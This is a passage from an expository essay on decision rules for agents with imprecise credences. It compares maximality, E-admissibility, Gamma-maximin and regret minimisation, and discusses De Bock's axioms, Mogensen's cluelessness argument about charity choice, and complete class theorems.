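Bradley also describes a rule that minimises regret, the most by which an option's expected utility could fall short of the best available. This rule has a similar problem, but it does better in one awkward case. Suppose that, in Bradley's earlier choice between a £1 bet on one head and a £1 bet on ten in a row, the second bet also pays a penny for certain. The second bet still looks much worse, but it is better if heads is almost impossible. For an agent whose credence in heads ranges over [0, 1], minimising regret rules out the second bet, whereas maximality and E-admissibility permit it and Γ-maximin requires it.

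Mixtures give a reason to prefer E-admissibility. In Troffaes's example with six gambles, maximality permits a sure 2.35 and Γ-maximin requires it. But taking gamble 2 with probability 0.2 and gamble 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Troffaes suggests the sure 2.35 perhaps shouldn't count as optimal, while Bradley finds it odd to reject an option because of a mixture that isn't available. If all the mixtures are available, maximality and E-admissibility usually agree. But Schervish and colleagues show that maximality can still permit an option that isn't best under any probability function in the credal set if the set leaves out part of its boundary.

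In a long decision problem, an agent can save a lot of calculation by starting from the final choice, discarding the continuations its rule rejects, and working backwards. Interval dominance doesn't allow this, because whether it rejects an option can depend on what else the agent owns. Suppose an agent whose credence in H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 owns two tickets that each pay 1 if H is true, and can add either a third ticket or a sure 0.8. The third ticket has an expected value of at most 0.7, so interval dominance rejects it. But if the agent counts the tickets it already has, its total expected value ranges from 0.9 to 2.1 with the third ticket and from 1.4 to 2.2 with the sure payment. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both. Maximality permits only the sure payment in both cases, because the sure payment has the higher expected value on every probability function in the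 agent's set, whatever else the agent owns.

Even under maximality or E-admissibility, the agent still has to compare the plans that remain. Otherwise it could refuse both of Elga's bets.

### Axioms for maximality and E-admissibility

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, approaches the dispute from the other direction. He starts with conditions on choices, without assuming that the agent has any probabilities, and proves which rules satisfy them. He calls a choice rule Archimedean if it meets a group of conditions that come to roughly this:

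- Adding the same payoffs to every option leaves the permissible options the same.
- The agent's preferences fit together. For example, it welcomes any sure gain, and if it welcomes each of two gambles it welcomes both together.
- If the agent rejects an option, it believes that some alternative would still be better after subtracting a small enough fee. It need not know which alternative, or how small a fee.

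Two further conditions separate the rules. Under the *binary* condition, an option is permissible exactly when it is permissible against each rival alone. Under the *mixing* condition, in effect, an agent that would reject an option if mixtures of its rivals were available also rejects it when those mixtures are unavailable.

De Bock proves that a rule is Archimedean and binary if and only if it is maximality for some credal set. A rule is Archimedean and mixing if and only if it is E-admissibility for some credal set. A rule that is Archimedean, binary and mixing maximises expected utility with a single probability function.

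A supporter of maximality therefore has to deny mixing, and a supporter of E-admissibility has to deny the binary condition. Anyone who finds both conditions compelling and also accepts the Archimedean conditions has an argument for precise credences.

In the choice between a, b and the sure 0.45, the dispute is about whether the agent must identify a particular better option before rejecting an option. A fair coin toss between a and b is worth 0.5 on every credence function, so by the mixing condition the agent should conclude that either a or b is better than 0.45, even if nothing settles which. A supporter of maximality rejects the sure payment only if a particular alternative is better. The earlier example of the two medical experts gives some support to the mixing condition, since it called for the same kind of either-or judgement.

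Γ-maximin already fails the first Archimedean condition. With the range [0.3, 0.7], it requires the agent to choose a sure 0.45 over a. But if the agent will also receive b either way, Γ-maximin requires a, because a and b together pay exactly 1, while 0.45 and b together could be worth only 0.75. Bradley's independence requirement rules out similar reversals. A defender of Γ-maximin will say that b isn't a neutral addition because it hedges a.

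Teddy Seidenfeld favoured E-admissibility over Γ-maximin because of how the two rules guide choices over time. Γ-maximin ranks all options but violates independence, which E-admissibility keeps by giving up the complete ranking. Seidenfeld argued that agents who violate independence will pay to avoid free information, as the agent with the painted coin did. Under E-admissibility, a plan that is best on some function at the start remains best on that function after the agent conditionalises. The agent may therefore always continue with the plan, which Γ-maximin can forbid. This is an advantage, though E-admissibility may also permit the agent to abandon the plan.

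### Using a rule to choose a rule

An agent could try to decide which rule to adopt, but it would need a rule for that decision too. Suppose it knows that it will face a choice between a and a sure 0.45, and its range for H is [0.3, 0.7]. If it adopts Γ-maximin, it will get 0.45, and if it adopts Γ-maximax, it will get a. Γ-maximin recommends adopting Γ-maximin, since a's lowest expected value is 0.3. Γ-maximax recommends adopting Γ-maximax, since a's highest expected value is 0.7. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either. The agent therefore faces the original choice again, and the rules would disagree in the same way about which of them it should use to choose a rule.

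Nor does self-recommendation settle the contest, since very different rules can pass that test.

Testing the rules on many sample problems doesn't avoid the regress either, because the ranking of the rules depends on how much weight each problem gets. In the betting simulations, for example, the imprecise players did worse mainly on strongly biased coins. To know how much weight to give those coins, an agent would need much of the precise opinion that it lacks.

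Still, the agent can reject some options without first choosing a rule. If one option is worse than another on every function in the set, then maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin all reject it. Bradley treats this as a minimum requirement of rational choice and doubts that any stricter rule is compelling. He prefers maximality to E-admissibility for this reason, but admits that maximality permits some options that no sensible person would take. With a very wide credal set, it may permit nearly all of them.

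### Mogensen's two charities

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) argues that this happens when people try to do as much good as possible. According to *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about $5,000 by distributing bed nets. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant an ill child's wish. The choice is easy if judged by these direct effects.

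But saving lives also affects population growth, which in turn affects natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the long-run future of civilisation. These indirect effects may be far larger than the direct ones, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. Suppose the bed nets do 1 unit more direct good, but the difference in indirect effects could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The total difference then ranges from −999 to 1,001, so maximality permits either donation. If the nets did 10 units more direct good, the range would be −990 to 1,010, and maximality would still permit either.

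Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory takes seriously both the long-term future and our uncertainty about it while supporting the usual recommendations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial ways to help others.

Other rules don't obviously do better. E-admissibility agrees with maximality when there are only two options. Γ-maximin gives an answer, but one that depends entirely on the most pessimistic account of each charity's indirect effects. An agent with precise credences also gets an answer, but the answer would reverse if the agent changed its estimate of the indirect difference from 0 to −2.

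DiGiovanni thinks people who find this result absurd are blaming the wrong thing. Maximality gives clear advice about everyday aims, since no plausible probability function makes it safer to wander blindly along a road than to use the pavement. If it gives little advice about improving the entire future, that goal may be too ambitious. He also thinks we shouldn't make our beliefs more precise just to get the moral verdicts we want.

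He suggests comparing options by their total consequences only as far as the evidence allows, then choosing among the remaining options on other grounds. For instance, an agent might recognise a duty to help end a moral atrocity that is happening now, which gives it a reason to act even if it can't tell how doing so will affect the distant future. But this doesn't much help a donor who wants to know which charity does more good overall. Consequences may also matter under other moral views, in which case the same uncertainty can affect what an agent should do under those views.

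### Degrees of justification and third options

In 2025 and 2026, critics of maximality argued that it or a different rule can still support more definite judgements. One objection is that maximality gives a single probability function too much power. Suppose an action's expected effect, compared with doing nothing, ranges from losing 0.001 lives to saving a million. Maximality permits doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence raises the lower end to saving 0.001 lives, maximality requires the action.

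A graded measure of justification would avoid the jump. When the range includes values on both sides of 0, the action's degree of justification could be:

(low + high) / (high − low)

This is close to 1 when almost the whole range is positive, and close to −1 when almost all of it is negative. In the example it is almost exactly 1. To compare two actions when neither is better on every function, one can divide the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by half the sum of the ranges' widths. The Hurwicz rule with λ = 1/2 also prefers the action with the higher midpoint, but this measure indicates how strong the preference is.

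Comparing midpoints has a familiar drawback. In the next table, p₁ to p₄ are the extreme functions in a credal set, and Z is something that will happen whichever action the agent takes. Z has expected values of −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the four functions.

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
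| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Action A has the higher midpoint when the agent considers the two actions alone, but B has the higher midpoint once the agent counts Z, even though Z adds the same amount to both on every credence function. Supporters of the midpoint rule can reply, as defenders of Γ-maximin do, that the agent should care about its total prospects, which Z changes.

The graded measure also depends on the numbers a clueless agent is least able to supply. The donation to buy bed nets has a range from −999 to 1,001, so its degree of justification compared with the donation to Make-A-Wish is 0.001. If the lower end were −1,005 instead, the degree would be about −0.002. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can say which end of such a range is further from 0. The graded measure is therefore much more convincing when one end is clearly further from 0 than when both are huge and uncertain.

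The second objection relies on cases with more than two options. Suppose an agent can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain, and its credence in X ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. Neither gamble is better than saving one life on every credence function in the agent's set. Maximality therefore permits saving one life, even though on every function at least one of the gambles has an expected value of 50 or more lives saved. If the agent can choose between the gambles by tossing a fair coin, the expected number of lives saved is 50 on every function.

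This example clearly illustrates the appeal of the mixing condition. Supporters of maximality can answer that their rule does forbid saving one life when the coin is available. They may also dislike having to prefer the toss, because once the coin has landed, the agent no longer prefers the gamble the coin selected to saving one life. Even so, with 100 lives at stake, choosing to save one is hard to defend, and E-admissibility gives the more plausible verdict.

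Whether this helps Mogensen's donor is much less clear. Critics suggested that many ordinary choices, such as giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish, aren't best on any function, since reflection would never show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. But E-admissibility permits options that tie for best, so it forbids giving $5 only if every function ranks some other option strictly higher. And if giving to Make-A-Wish and giving to the Against Malaria Foundation are each best on some function, E-admissibility still permits the donor to do either.

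### The edges of the set

If an exact credence is arbitrary, a range seems to be too, since specifying it takes two unsupported numbers instead of one. For example, it is unclear why an agent's credence should cover [0.45, 0.65] and not [0.42, 0.66].

DiGiovanni answers by distinguishing two kinds of arbitrariness. One comes from adding something to our beliefs that no principle we accept supports, such as a preference for 0.55 over 0.56. The other comes from using exact numbers to describe a vague state of mind. He thinks the edges of a credal set are vague, like the boundary of a heap. Any exact endpoints are then an imperfect model, but choosing them needn't add an unsupported belief. Having to make some choices arbitrarily also doesn't make it reasonable to make all of them that way.

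Someone with a precise credence of 0.55 can give part of this answer too, by treating that number as a rough model of a vague belief near it. DiGiovanni therefore also has to claim that our principles often leave a wide range of credences open. That is plausible for the stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish, but not for a coin that the agent knows is fair.

A sceptic can still ask how much support a probability function needs to belong in the set. DiGiovanni appeals to principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses and so counts against a function on which the sun will probably not rise tomorrow. He admits that there is no exact way to weigh such principles against each other, but he thinks everyone faces this problem. His answer shows that arbitrariness in the edges of the set is no reason to prefer precise credences. But the edges still affect what the agent may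 do, so if they are vague, it will sometimes be vague whether an option is permissible.

Giving each function in the set a weight and averaging them doesn't obviously help. The weights need support too, and equal weights depend on how we describe the possibilities, just as the probabilities for the 100 km drive did.

### What complete class theorems establish

Precise Bayesians also have a positive argument, based on what statisticians call complete class theorems. Abraham Wald proved the first of these in the 1940s. In a simple version, there are finitely many states and options, and the agent can randomise. If no alternative is better than a given option in every state, then that option maximises expected utility under at least one probability function.

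With two states, the proof can be shown on a graph. Each option is a point, with its payoff if H is true on the horizontal axis and its payoff if H is false on the vertical axis. The mixtures fill the area between the points. If no point in this area is both higher and further to the right than the chosen option, we can draw a straight line through that option with the whole area on or below it. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a probability function on which the option is best.

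Suppose the agent can take a, b, a sure payment of 0.6, or any mixture of them. No mixture does better than the sure payment in both states, and the sure payment has the highest expected utility at any credence in H from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent with the range [0.3, 0.7] that uses Γ-maximin also takes the sure payment. This choice is consistent with a credence of 0.5 or 0.42, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the agent has either.

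The theorem is harder to satisfy when the agent chooses a whole plan, because a single probability function then has to fit the entire plan. But an agent with a credal set can do this by coordinating its choices, without changing its beliefs. The theorem also doesn't require the probability function to be reasonable. Someone who is 99% confident of H for no reason can satisfy it as easily as someone who has studied the evidence.

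The weights also don't have to be degrees of belief. If an agent gives payoffs twice as much weight when H is true as when it is false, it may have a credence of 2/3 in H, or it may have a credence of 1/2 and care twice as much about what it receives if H is true. To tell which, we need to know something about the agent besides its choices between these options.
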